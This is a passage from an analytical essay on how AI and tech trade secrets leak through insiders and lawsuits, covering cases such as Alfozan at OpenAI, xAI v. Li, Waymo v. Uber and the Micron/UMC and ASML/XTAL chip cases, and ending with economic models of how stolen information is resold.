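The best-known case at OpenAI involves Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined the company in July 2025. Around 30 September 2026, staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room that he had no permission to use. OpenAI dismissed him, and the FBI arrested him on 9 October. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, said that Alfozan had hidden the device to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, and called protecting such technology one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities, according to Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026). Prosecutors have charged him with a much narrower offence, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, but his lawyers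 plan to ask for a delay.

OpenAI said in October that it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The statement is reassuring about the codebase, but it does not cover what people say in meetings. When executives and researchers discuss how a new model works, they may reveal an algorithmic insight that someone can remember, record or repeat.

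In November prosecutors gave more detail about what they had found. Alfozan's laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government, according to *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of Financial Times reporting. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) describes a filing in which prosecutors said many of the recordings involved "what may be trade secrets". They said he had used AI to transcribe recordings, renamed the files to describe their content and uploaded some to Dropbox. He had also photographed a confidential document about a partnership.

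Prosecutors say that he recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September, but installed the device in the conference room only on the 28th, two days before staff found it. Investigators later found a similar device in his bag. If the allegations are correct, OpenAI found the conference room device quickly in its check, but most of the recording had already happened.

The alleged Saudi connection is suggestive. Prosecutors say that Alfozan exchanged frequent messages with a member of the royal family, who told him about a planned Saudi AI initiative and urged him to join. He agreed, but said he would not leave until his OpenAI shares had vested, according to Mint's *Links to Saudi royal family, plans to leave US* (2026). He was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket three days after his arrest. His wife and baby left the day after the arrest, on tickets that a Saudi military official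 had bought. Prosecutors also say that he repeatedly used an OpenAI tool to look for details of the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, and that he was in contact with the communications minister.

Some of this has an ordinary explanation. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and hosted a round table in San Francisco that the minister attended, so a government that wanted to build an AI industry would be eager to hire him whether or not he had stolen anything. Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026) notes that the October filing included no claim that the royal had told him to plant a device or take information.

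The alleged searches are harder to explain as recruitment. Knowing what OpenAI's executives said in private would help someone negotiating with the company on Saudi Arabia's behalf, but it would also help an employee who wanted to arrive at a new job well informed. Alfozan's lawyers portray him as an overly curious tinkerer who meant no harm. Curiosity might explain building a recorder, but it less convincingly explains sorting and transcribing dozens of meetings, if prosecutors have described the files accurately.

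The prosecutors have become more cautious. In October they called Alfozan a danger to national security. In November they said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A week later one of them told the court that Alfozan had trade-secret material on his computer. Both statements can be true, because he could have had the material without stealing it. Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" in the case at that point.

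According to the government, Alfozan made recordings and kept them. Uploading them to his own Dropbox account would have created another copy without giving it to anyone else, and prosecutors have not publicly identified anyone who received one. As with Ding, the FBI stepped in just before a one-way flight, so we do not know what Alfozan would have done with the recordings in Riyadh.

### Chip secrets and Iran

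In February 2026 prosecutors in California announced charges against three engineers, two of whom had worked at Google, over secrets about mobile phone processors. According to the indictment, one of them photographed a work screen showing another company's secrets the night before travelling to Iran, and a device linked to that person later opened the photographs there. The engineers are charged with conspiracy, theft of trade secrets and obstruction of justice, but not with economic espionage.

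If the allegation is true, secret material physically reached Iran, but that does not show that the Iranian government or anyone else there received it. A person who opens photographs on their own device while abroad is still the only one who has them. Headlines about secrets "sent to Iran" could therefore describe anything from a family visit with a careless employee's files to a delivery to the state. The material also has limited relevance to AI companies, since a phone processor is very different from the machines that train large models.

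### Are foreign spies already inside?

Some people think court cases are a poor guide to whether stolen AI research reaches foreign governments, because a competent intelligence service would not get caught. They argue that foreign states want AI companies' secrets and have the means to get them, and that the companies' security is too weak to stop them. If they are right, at least one state probably has access already.

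The first premise, that foreign governments want the technology, is easy to accept. China runs talent programmes to attract people with technical skills, and the alleged messages to Alfozan show similar eagerness in Saudi Arabia. But a state that wants the technology may still choose to get it lawfully, by hiring engineers, buying products or paying for its own research. Most of the state-linked organisations in Ding's case were potential customers or investors, and nobody has shown that they knew he had stolen anything.

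The strongest states can spend far more on one operation than recruiting an insider is likely to cost. Smaller states may have to rely on people who already have a personal connection to them, which limits whom they can approach and which companies they can reach.

There is more public evidence on how easily an insider can take documents. Ding copied Google's documents for about a year before the company noticed anything. His lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents. In early December 2023 Google noticed that he had uploaded 66 files, but an investigator closed the matter after Ding signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material. The company learned of his start-up weeks later from an outside tip. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized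 and feeble". A thief who avoided public presentations might have escaped notice altogether.

Outsiders have also broken into AI companies' systems. In 2023 a hacker entered OpenAI's internal forum and took details about the design of the company's technology from employees' posts. The security firm Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI's main code repository was more serious, because a spy with the same access could have read the code. In October 2026 researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said it had not reached model weights, source code or conversations, and that Cathedral had overstated the risk.

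These intrusions make the argument more plausible, because a state could probably do what two small security firms did. But the intrusions exposed different things. Salary records help a spy decide whom to approach, forum posts may contain an insight, and a repository may contain a whole training pipeline. None of the three intrusions is reported to have reached model weights, and there is no public evidence that a foreign government was behind any of them.

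The conclusion also depends heavily on what "access" means. At least one state has very likely obtained something confidential from a leading AI company at some point. Claiming that a particular state has a source inside a particular company today goes much further, and claiming that the source can supply the company's best research on request goes further still.

Suppose there are five leading companies and four capable states, and each state has a 10% chance of having a source in each company. If the chances for these 20 pairs are independent, the probability that at least one state has a source somewhere is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Someone could therefore be almost 90% sure that spies are inside the industry while thinking it unlikely that China has a source at Anthropic. In reality the chances are not independent, because a state that is good at penetrating one company is probably good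 at penetrating others. With the same 10% chance per pair, this would make the overall probability lower than 88%.

The International AI Safety Report, an independent expert assessment chaired by Yoshua Bengio, found no confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic do not change that, going by the companies' own statements. The lack of confirmed thefts is some evidence that stealing weights is difficult or rare, since a large transfer is easier to detect than a conversation. It is much weaker evidence about insights, which someone can carry away in memory.

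Companies can confirm only the thefts they discover, and they do not always disclose them promptly. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI became public the following year. If companies caught one thief in ten, two known thieves might imply about twenty in all. But no delivery of an AI company's secrets to a foreign state has been publicly confirmed, so there is no count of deliveries to scale up in the same way. The case for hidden access has to rest on the motives and abilities of states and the weaknesses of companies, which make it plausible but don't show how common it is.

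### What a departing insider would add

A former employee's copy of a company's repository could give a state its first detailed view of how the company trains its models. The copy adds very little if the state already has everything in the repository, since the state's own version is probably newer.

Most real cases would fall somewhere between the two. Let *q* be the chance that a departing insider's copy reaches a given state, *p* the chance that the state already has a source in the company, and *c* the chance that such a source has already supplied the material in question. The chance that the state gains something new from the insider is then

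*q* × (1 − *p* × *c*).

The table uses a *q* of 5%, chosen only for illustration.

| Chance that the state has a source (*p*) | If the source has certainly supplied the material (*c* = 100%) | If there is a 30% chance that it has (*c* = 30%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 3.7% |

If a spy inside the company can supply everything, an insider's copy is nine times more likely to add something when the chance that the state already has such a spy (*p*) is 10% than when it is 90%. The difference is small if the spy can supply only some of the material. For example, an employee who works on one product may never see the training methods for another. A departing researcher's files may therefore still be useful to a state that already has spies inside.

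The formula treats *q* as fixed, but a state that already has a source may be better at finding departing employees. The source can tell it who is about to resign, who is short of money and who worked on which project. If so, the state would gain less from a new copy but be more likely to get one.

The formula also covers only one state. If China already had a copy of a company's training code, a former employee's copy could still be new to Saudi Arabia, a start-up or a rival American laboratory. The employee's copy would add little for them only if China were willing to share its own.

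## Whether stolen code reaches the next employer, and goes further

About three quarters of the intellectual-property thieves in the Carnegie Mellon cases were joining a competitor or starting a business, so stolen code is more likely to go first to a new employer than to a foreign state. But outsiders cannot see the new employer's repositories, and the employer has little reason to search them for evidence against itself. Court cases therefore usually contain much more detail about how an engineer took the code than about what the next company received.

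### Xuechen Li and xAI's code

The best-documented case at an AI company involves xAI, the maker of the Grok models, which Elon Musk founded. Xuechen Li joined in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped train Grok. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), his work gave him access to components across all the company's technology. He sold about $7 million of his xAI shares in the summer of 2025 and received the last payment on 25 July. xAI says he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled on the same day. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI that was due to start on 19 August.

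The complaint describes the files only in general terms, as "cutting-edge AI technologies" that could save a competitor billions of dollars. That estimate comes from a company seeking an injunction, and no court has tested it. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that by the first hearing, in early September, the allegation was that Li had taken xAI's "entire code base".

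Li signed a certificate on his last day, 1 August, stating that he had returned all of xAI's documents. The company noticed the copying on 11 August, during a routine review of its security logs, and demanded the files back that day. That was 17 days after the alleged upload, ample time to send a copy to someone else.

Li met xAI's lawyers on 14 and 15 August, with his own criminal lawyer present. xAI says he admitted, in conversation and in a handwritten statement, that he had taken the files and tried to hide it by deleting logs and by renaming and compressing files. He then agreed to let experts copy his devices and accounts, but he did not supply the current password for the main account holding the files. xAI says he had changed that password on the day of its demand, and his lawyer said he could not remember it. The experts also found accounts that Li had not mentioned, and he had uploaded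 xAI material to some of them.

Li has denied wrongdoing, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). This does not necessarily contradict the admissions, because someone can admit copying files and still dispute that they were trade secrets or that anyone else received them. xAI's account of the admissions does not suggest that Li said he gave the files to anyone else.

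### The orders on Li's devices

Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order on 2 September 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and Permitting Expedited Discovery* (2025) required Li to hand over his personal devices and online accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's information. He also had to list every place where he had kept it and help recover any forgotten passwords. The order barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, and from discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that the deletion was complete.

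OpenAI withdrew its offer, so Li never worked there. The order and the withdrawal probably reduced the risk that he would pass the code on at work. They could do less about any copy he had already sent elsewhere, because an examiner can search only the accounts and devices that someone has identified.

*The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a series of posts from the American law firm Beck Reed Riden, reports that FBI agents searched Li's home, car, hotel room and person the day before xAI sued. They took three phones, several computers and a flash drive, and Li learned that he was the subject of a criminal investigation. His lawyers then argued that naming his devices and accounts would amount to testifying against himself. Lin ruled that he had to attend a deposition but could invoke his Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination one question at a time.

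xAI's suit against Li was still going on in June 2026, according to Reuters. There is no public report of criminal charges against him. The person who knows best whether the code went anywhere therefore has a strong legal reason not to say, whatever the answer is.

### Why Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI separately in September 2025, accusing it of using the recruitment of eight xAI employees to obtain secrets. It relied on the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the federal law under which owners of trade secrets can bring civil claims. The act covers three kinds of misappropriation: acquiring a secret that one knows or should know someone obtained improperly, disclosing a secret without consent, and using it without consent. xAI had to connect OpenAI itself to at least one of these. It also argued that OpenAI was liable for what the former xAI employees had done, but for that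 it had to show that they had used a secret in their new jobs to benefit OpenAI.

Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026 but allowed xAI to file a new version. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). She accepted that xAI might have claims against a couple of the employees. A few weeks earlier, she had given her provisional reasoning on each of them in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026).

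An OpenAI recruiter messaged with Li on Signal and replied "nw!" to something he wrote around the time of one of the downloads, but xAI did not know what Li had written. Lin did not think this made it plausible that OpenAI had encouraged Li to steal anything. Li also never became an OpenAI employee, so he could not have used the code as one. Beck Reed Riden points out that xAI therefore weakened its case against OpenAI by keeping Li from working there.

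Jimmy Fraiture is the only person in the case who allegedly copied source code and then went to work for OpenAI. xAI said that he transferred the code to a personal device the day after accepting OpenAI's offer, about a month before starting there in a similar role. He also allegedly took a video of Musk discussing xAI's plans. OpenAI says Fraiture deleted the material before he joined. Lin found nothing in the complaint to suggest that he had used it afterwards. She reasoned that if his similar role were enough to make OpenAI liable, companies would face liability whenever a new hire had secretly kept files from their last job.

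The clearest transfer in the case may not have involved OpenAI. Courthouse News Service reports that two other former employees admitted keeping xAI work chats on their own devices and later sharing information from the chats with an unnamed third party. Lin could not infer from the complaint that the chats contained trade secrets or that the two had shared them as part of their work for OpenAI. The sharing still matters for diffusion because material from inside xAI reached at least one more party.

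xAI then asked for a six-month pause to gather evidence. Lin refused, saying that it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The company filed its new complaint in March, and this time it concentrated on a presentation that Li had given while OpenAI was recruiting him.

### The interview presentation

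Engineers who apply to OpenAI typically present a past project, and xAI alleged that Li had presented his work on Grok 4 to specialists in the same field. xAI said his slides covered its training recipes, the methods that had given the best results, and the problems it had met in training. An xAI engineer confirmed that the slides contained several trade secrets. If this is accurate, Li may have revealed algorithmic insights to a competitor without giving it any code.

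Lin dismissed this version with prejudice on 15 June 2026, so xAI cannot bring the same claim again in her court. Her reasons are in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*. She began with the invitation to present, reasoning that employers routinely ask candidates about previous work and that xAI had no facts showing that OpenAI had asked for proprietary methods.

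She then considered whether OpenAI's engineers knew, or should have known, that they were hearing trade secrets. It was unclear how much detail Li had given. An xAI engineer might easily recognise xAI's secrets on a slide, but this did not show that someone from another company would.

The "confidential material" label on the first slide is weaker evidence than it looks. xAI did not claim that Li had displayed the slides, so he might have used them only as notes. Even if the interviewers saw the label, they might have thought it referred to his own confidentiality agreement with OpenAI about the recruitment. And much of what a company calls confidential is sensitive but not a trade secret. Lin contrasted this with an earlier case in which a company allegedly received a technical report marked as Genentech's, with an instruction not to show it to anyone else.

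xAI also wanted the court to draw a conclusion from Li's silence, because he had invoked the Fifth Amendment when asked whether he had shared secrets with OpenAI. Lin replied that, even if one inferred from this that he had, it would not show that OpenAI knew what it was receiving.

Finally, she held that the claim would fail even if OpenAI had known, because the company had at most received the secrets passively. She read the act to mean that a company acquires a secret only if it does something to get it.

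### What the rulings show about transfer

Lin did not have to decide whether Li had disclosed anything. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case at this stage, before any trial or testimony, the judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would make the defendant liable. OpenAI has said it never acquired xAI's secrets, and that may be correct, but the rulings do not establish it.

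They are consistent with at least three versions of the interview. Li may have described his work without revealing anything confidential. He may have given away a training recipe that his listeners took for ordinary shop talk. Or the listeners may have realised what it was and kept listening. In the last two versions, OpenAI would be the first recipient of an xAI insight, but xAI would have no claim against it under Lin's reading of the law, so a count of successful lawsuits would miss both.

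Some evidence weighs against a transfer of the code itself. xAI had a strong incentive to find one, and its experts had examined at least some of Li's devices, but the June ruling mentions no claim by xAI that a stolen file had turned up on an OpenAI system. This makes it less likely that he sent the code to OpenAI from one of the devices the experts searched. It is weaker evidence about the account they could not open, and almost no evidence about what he said in the interview.

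### Apple and OpenAI accuse each other

Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu, in July 2026. The alleged secrets concern the design, manufacture and supply of devices, not AI code. Apple says both men opened internal Apple files after leaving and that OpenAI hired Apple staff partly to learn Apple's secrets. Both companies say OpenAI has hired roughly 400 Apple employees for its hardware work.

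All three defendants deny the allegations, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI Says Apple Has Only Itself to Blame in Trade-Secret Fight* (2026). Liu says he opened documents only to help former colleagues, who kept contacting him with questions. Tan says he returned Apple's prototypes and kept only non-confidential material, such as a checklist for departing staff. OpenAI blames Apple for encouraging employees to use personal iCloud accounts for work, which makes it hard for them to leave without taking something. That could well explain why files remained in a personal account, but not what anyone did with them afterwards.

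In October OpenAI made a similar accusation against someone who had moved from Apple to OpenAI and returned to Apple after six months. OpenAI says this person sent more than 100 confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts on 2 June, their last day, and at some point presented OpenAI's plans to senior Apple managers. Apple replied that its review had found no evidence for this and that it had found no OpenAI files in the repositories connected with the person's work, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026). Apple also said OpenAI had not told it about the alleged presentation.

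If true, OpenAI's claim about the presentation would matter most for judging how far the information spread, because managers at a presentation can learn a product plan without receiving any files. Apple's search of its repositories would not detect that. No court has decided either company's claims. Each company has a commercial reason to portray the other as a thief, and the accused employees have reasons to portray their behaviour as innocent.

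### How a court infers that a company used stolen code

If xAI had been allowed to continue, it would have had to show that OpenAI used the code, which outsiders can rarely observe directly. In older industries the signs are often visible. For example, a salesperson leaves with a customer list, and six months later the new employer is calling those customers. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD*, a case about design software, the rival's program allegedly reproduced unusual bugs from Autodesk's software that an independent team would be very unlikely to introduce.

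*WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019) is probably the most useful precedent for AI. WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused its former chief executive and its former head of hardware of involvement in a scheme to copy its source code for a competing company, AllRide. WeRide could not yet compare the two companies' code, so Beck Reed Riden describes how the court reasoned from what people could see on the road:

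1. AllRide publicly demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after one of the former employees had left WeRide.
2. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed those abilities independently in that time.
3. AllRide had mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put it on the bumper or the rear-view mirror. According to the expert, WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar in that position.

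The court granted a preliminary injunction, which requires the judge to find that the plaintiff is likely to win but is not a final verdict. In 2020 it ruled against AllRide by default because the defendants had destroyed evidence. A full comparison of the code therefore never confirmed the inference, although the destruction of evidence counts against AllRide's account.

The argument from speed depends on accurately estimating how fast an honest team could work, which is harder for AI companies in 2026. They constantly release new abilities, several of them work on the same problems, and their AI agents write code faster than seemed possible in 2019. If a competitor matched one of xAI's results within ten weeks, theft would be one explanation among several. Shared details with no practical purpose would be better evidence, such as an identical mistake in a training script or the same odd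 name for a setting.

Beck Reed Riden argues that AI cases are especially hard because even the companies cannot fully explain how their models work. This makes it hard to prove that a stolen technique improved a particular model. It matters much less for a stolen codebase, which is text that an expert can read and compare line by line. The bigger difficulties are getting a court to order the comparison and recognising code that someone has rewritten. An AI agent can now quickly translate a training pipeline into another style, keeping the ideas intact but leaving few matching lines.

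### Waymo, Uber and Tesla

Experts did examine a rival's code after *Waymo v. Uber*. In December 2015, Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving project, now called Waymo, downloaded about 14,000 files. Many concerned lidar, the laser sensors that help a car measure its surroundings. He resigned the next month and founded a company called Otto, which Uber bought in 2016.

Uber acknowledged that in March 2016 Levandowski had told its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, of five discs containing Google information. According to Uber, Kalanick said he did not want them at the company, and Levandowski replied that he had destroyed them. Uber also said it had not found the 14,000 files on its servers. The judge, William Alsup, nevertheless concluded in May 2017 that at least some information from the files seemed to have seeped into Uber's lidar work.

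Waymo and Uber settled during the trial in February 2018. Uber gave Waymo shares worth about $245 million, and Uber's new chief executive said he did not believe that any trade secrets had reached the company. The settlement provided for an independent expert to review Uber's software. In November 2019 Uber told investors that the expert had made adverse findings about certain functions, and that it might have to redesign them or pay Waymo for a licence.

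This is fairly good evidence that something of Waymo's ended up in Uber's software. It is weaker evidence that Levandowski's files were the source, because the expert reviewed software and many of the files described hardware. Several other engineers had also moved from Google to Otto and could have brought the knowledge in their heads. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing one document, an internal progress report, and was sentenced to 18 months in prison, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

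Tesla's case against Guangzhi Cao revealed less about the rival. Cao worked on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and in January 2019 joined XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars. He admitted uploading Autopilot source code to his personal iCloud account while still at Tesla, but denied giving any of it to XPeng. Tesla did not sue XPeng, but it tried to obtain the company's code for comparison. XPeng objected that Tesla wanted to rummage through its intellectual property.

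Tesla and Cao settled in April 2021, and he paid Tesla an undisclosed sum. No comparison of the two companies' code has become public. XPeng's objection is little evidence of whether it had Tesla's code, because it may have had nothing to hide and still not wanted a competitor to read its software. Outsiders can conclude only that the code left Tesla's control and that Cao then worked for a competitor.

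### Two chains in the chip industry

In most of these disputes, the technology is not known to have gone beyond the new employer. In two chip industry cases, however, the new employer had a Chinese partner or affiliate that stood to receive it next.

The Taiwanese chip manufacturer UMC agreed in 2016 to develop memory chips with Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese state-owned company. UMC had little recent experience with this kind of chip. It had hired Stephen Chen, who had run a Taiwanese subsidiary of the American memory maker Micron. Chen recruited engineers from Micron who brought confidential files with them. When UMC's IT department found Micron material on an employee's computer, Chen approved two laptops that were not connected to the company network, so that staff could keep reading the files unnoticed. UMC admitted this when it pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in 2020, and paid a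 $60 million fine.

The files had therefore reached the new employer, and people there had used them. They may also have gone further, to Jinhua. UMC had a contract to develop technology for Jinhua, and Chen went on to run Jinhua's memory-chip business. But a federal judge, Maxine Chesney, acquitted Jinhua in February 2024 after a trial without a jury, finding that prosecutors had not proved their case.

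Material derived from Micron's files could still have reached Jinhua, despite the acquittal. Prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Jinhua had taken part in a crime, and a customer can receive a finished design without knowing that its supplier used stolen documents to make it. Linwei Ding's start-up could have benefited Chinese state customers in the same way, by selling them a platform built from Google's designs.

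The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Some employees of its Silicon Valley subsidiary left to work for XTAL, a start-up that made competing software for correcting the patterns a chip factory prints. In 2018, a California jury found that XTAL had misappropriated ASML's trade secrets, including source code, and awarded ASML $223 million. XTAL went bankrupt soon afterwards.

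XTAL's founder, Zongchang Yu, had also set up a company in Beijing, Dongfang Jingyuan Electron. Bloomberg reported in 2022, citing transcripts of the proceedings, that an engineer had taken all two million lines of an important ASML program and shared part of it with staff of both companies, in the United States and China. If that testimony is right, this is the clearest example here of stolen source code moving beyond one company. The jury's verdict concerned only XTAL, but ASML warned in its 2021 annual report that Dongfang was marketing products that might infringe ASML's rights, which Dongfang denied.

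Some newspapers treated the affair as Chinese espionage. ASML rejected that description in 2019 and said a handful of employees had broken the law to enrich themselves. Its account is at least as consistent with one founder having companies in two countries as with a state operation. The code could have crossed the Pacific because the two companies worked together, without anyone selling it or any government asking for it.

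The Jinhua and Dongfang cases are poor evidence of how often a stolen secret spreads beyond a new employer. They became famous partly because in each one the technology would end up at a Chinese company, and business arrangements for transferring it there already existed. A large American AI company that hires someone with stolen files usually has no such arrangement, and it may well prefer to refuse the files or keep them to itself.

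In the table, "not shown" means that no court ruling, guilty plea or published examination has established the step.

| Case | Taken | Reached the employer | Used | Went further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI to OpenAI (Li) | Admitted, according to xAI | Not shown; he never started work | Not shown | Not shown |
| xAI to OpenAI (Fraiture) | Alleged | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Apple to OpenAI | Alleged; denied | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
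| OpenAI to Apple | Alleged; denied | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| WeRide to AllRide | Likely, on a preliminary ruling | Likely | Likely | Not shown |
| Waymo to Uber | Yes | Some information, on a preliminary ruling | Adverse findings on some software; link to the files not shown | Not shown |
| Tesla to XPeng | Yes, he admitted the upload | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Micron to UMC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not shown; Jinhua acquitted |
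| ASML to XTAL | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reported from testimony; not part of the verdict |

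## What intermediaries gain by passing a secret on or keeping it

In most disputes between employers, nobody has shown that the stolen material went beyond the new company. The holders may have kept it to themselves or passed it on unnoticed, and court records rarely show which. Another approach is to ask what a holder would gain or lose by passing the code on. Economists have studied this question since the 1960s, mostly for lawful sellers of information. A thief has the same difficulties as a lawful seller but cannot ask a court for help.

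### Why a secret is hard to sell

A buyer does not know what a piece of information is worth until they have it, and by then they have already got it for free. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem, known as Arrow's paradox, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). For example, before anyone had published gradient clipping, someone who wanted to sell the trick to a competitor would have had to explain it to show that it was valuable, and would then have had nothing left to sell.

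A codebase is easier to demonstrate, because the seller can show a list of files or a few hundred lines and hold back the rest. This proves that the seller has something, but not that the code is complete, recent or able to run. Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, argues that buyers can know in advance whether information is relevant to them, but doubt whether the seller was able to obtain it and will deliver it honestly. An AI company can tell that a competitor's training pipeline would be useful without reading it, but needs to know that the seller had access to it and is offering a genuine copy.

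Arrow suggested that buyers who cannot check information may go by the average value of similar information in the past. This lowers the price of genuine code. If one offer in five is genuine and the rest are worthless, a buyer who values genuine code at $10 million but cannot tell the offers apart will pay at most $2 million. Someone who has genuine code and risks prison by selling it may decide that this is too little, while swindlers keep making offers.

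The other difficulty is that someone who sells stolen code keeps a copy and can sell it again, and the buyer can sell it too. Arrow noted that a single purchaser can destroy the seller's monopoly, because copying costs little or nothing. A thief cannot sue a customer who resells the code, as a software company could, and the customer cannot sue a thief who promises to sell only once and then sells again. That promise is hard to believe anyway, because the buyer cannot check that the thief has deleted every copy, and the thief would make money by breaking it.

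### How resale destroys the first seller's income

*Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2022) models how resale affects the price of information. One seller starts with information worth the same amount, *v*, to each of several buyers. Pairs of people meet at random and trade whenever they can gain from it, with a fixed share *w* of the gain going to the seller. Buyers can then resell the information to anyone who lacks it.

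If resale were impossible, the seller would earn *w* × *v* from every buyer. With resale, the price falls almost to zero as soon as two people have the information, provided that people meet often. To see why, consider the last buyer, who can get the information from either of two sellers. Let γ be the chance that a particular one of these sellers is the next to meet the buyer, reduced slightly to allow for the cost of waiting. It is therefore a little below one half. If the information is worth 1 and each pair splits its gain equally, the price is

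*p* = (1 − 2γ) / (2 − 3γ).

The buyer pays about 15% of what the information is worth when γ is 0.45, and about 4% when γ is 0.49. A seller who holds out for more has roughly an even chance of losing the sale to the other seller, while a buyer who holds out loses only a little time.

Buyers can foresee that the price will collapse after the first sale. If each could wait and buy second, the first price would also fall to nearly nothing. The seller can prevent this by picking one buyer and refusing to deal with anyone else until that buyer has paid. The chosen buyer then gains nothing by waiting, so the seller earns *w* × *v* from that sale and almost nothing afterwards. If the information is worth $1 million to each of ten buyers and each pair splits its gain equally, the seller earns about $500,000, instead of the $5 million it would earn by selling to all ten at that price.

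Ali and colleagues also found a way for the seller to earn as much as if resale were impossible. The seller collects money from all the buyers except one before releasing anything, then sells the information to the remaining buyer. The price then collapses, and the buyers who paid in advance get the information for almost nothing, which is what their advance payment was for. The buyers have to know how many others have already paid, and the paper proposes a public blockchain for this. Several companies and a state laboratory seem very unlikely to pay a thief in advance, on a public ledger, for code that none of them has seen.

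In an earlier version of the paper, Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun (2020) suggested dividing information into complementary pieces and charging for each one. This would suit a codebase better. A thief could sell the data-cleaning tools first and the training scripts a month later, and the buyer could test each part before paying for the next, although each delivery would give the police another chance to catch them.

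The price of stolen code collapses once two parties compete to sell it. This makes stealing code to sell less profitable, so fewer people should try. But it also helps stolen code spread, because almost anyone who wants it can then afford it.

### What a middleman can earn

In Ali and colleagues' model, anyone can trade with anyone, but stolen code probably moves between people who already know each other. Manea (2021), in *Bottleneck links, essential intermediaries, and competing paths of diffusion in networks*, studied information that can pass only along existing connections. A connection is a bottleneck if removing it would cut someone off from the information, and redundant if everyone could still get it another way. A seller can charge a good price across a bottleneck, but competition drives the price to zero across a redundant connection.

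Some people in this model have no use for the information and act only as intermediaries. For example, an engineer who has stolen some code might know only a broker, who knows a state laboratory that values the code at $10 million. If each pair splits its gain equally, the laboratory pays the broker $5 million and the broker pays the engineer $2.5 million. But if someone else with the same code contacts the laboratory, that person and the broker compete to sell it, so the laboratory pays almost nothing and the broker no longer has a reason to buy from the engineer.

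Manea (2018), in *Intermediation and Resale in Networks*, examined how middlemen profit in networks where traders resell goods to one another. Manea divided each network into layers and found that a trader's power as a middleman depended on how many layers separated the trader from the buyers. An ordinary good is a single item that moves along the chain, but when code is passed on, everyone in the chain keeps a copy and can start another chain.

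Manea noted in the 2021 paper that small criminal networks, such as those of insider traders, have few connections, so sellers in them can still make significant profits. Inside tips sometimes pass through four or more people, who reward each other with gifts and jobs. Stolen AI code would probably spread in a similar way, and a job is a natural way to pay an engineer. The price may therefore stay high for longer than Ali and colleagues' model suggests, because sellers compete only if a buyer knows more than one of them.

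### When a holder gains by selling

Both models assume that a holder loses nothing when someone else gets the information. This is often wrong for AI code, since a better training method gives its users a lead only over companies that lack it. Muto (1986), in *An Information Good Market with Symmetric Externalities*, studied how far information spreads through trade when new holders affect existing ones. According to Polanski's *Communication networks, externalities and the price of information*, Muto treated the loss of benefit to existing holders with each new holder as a basic property of these goods.

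Let *v*(*k*) be what the code is worth to each holder when *k* parties can use it, not counting the company that wrote it. In this example, with invented numbers, a sole user gets a value of 10. With two users each gets 4, with three each gets 3, and with four each gets 2.5. The largest drop comes when a second user gets the code, because the first loses its exclusive lead.

A sole user will not sell to an equally capable competitor. The seller would need at least 6, because its own value would fall from 10 to 4, but the buyer would gain only 4 and would pay no more than that.

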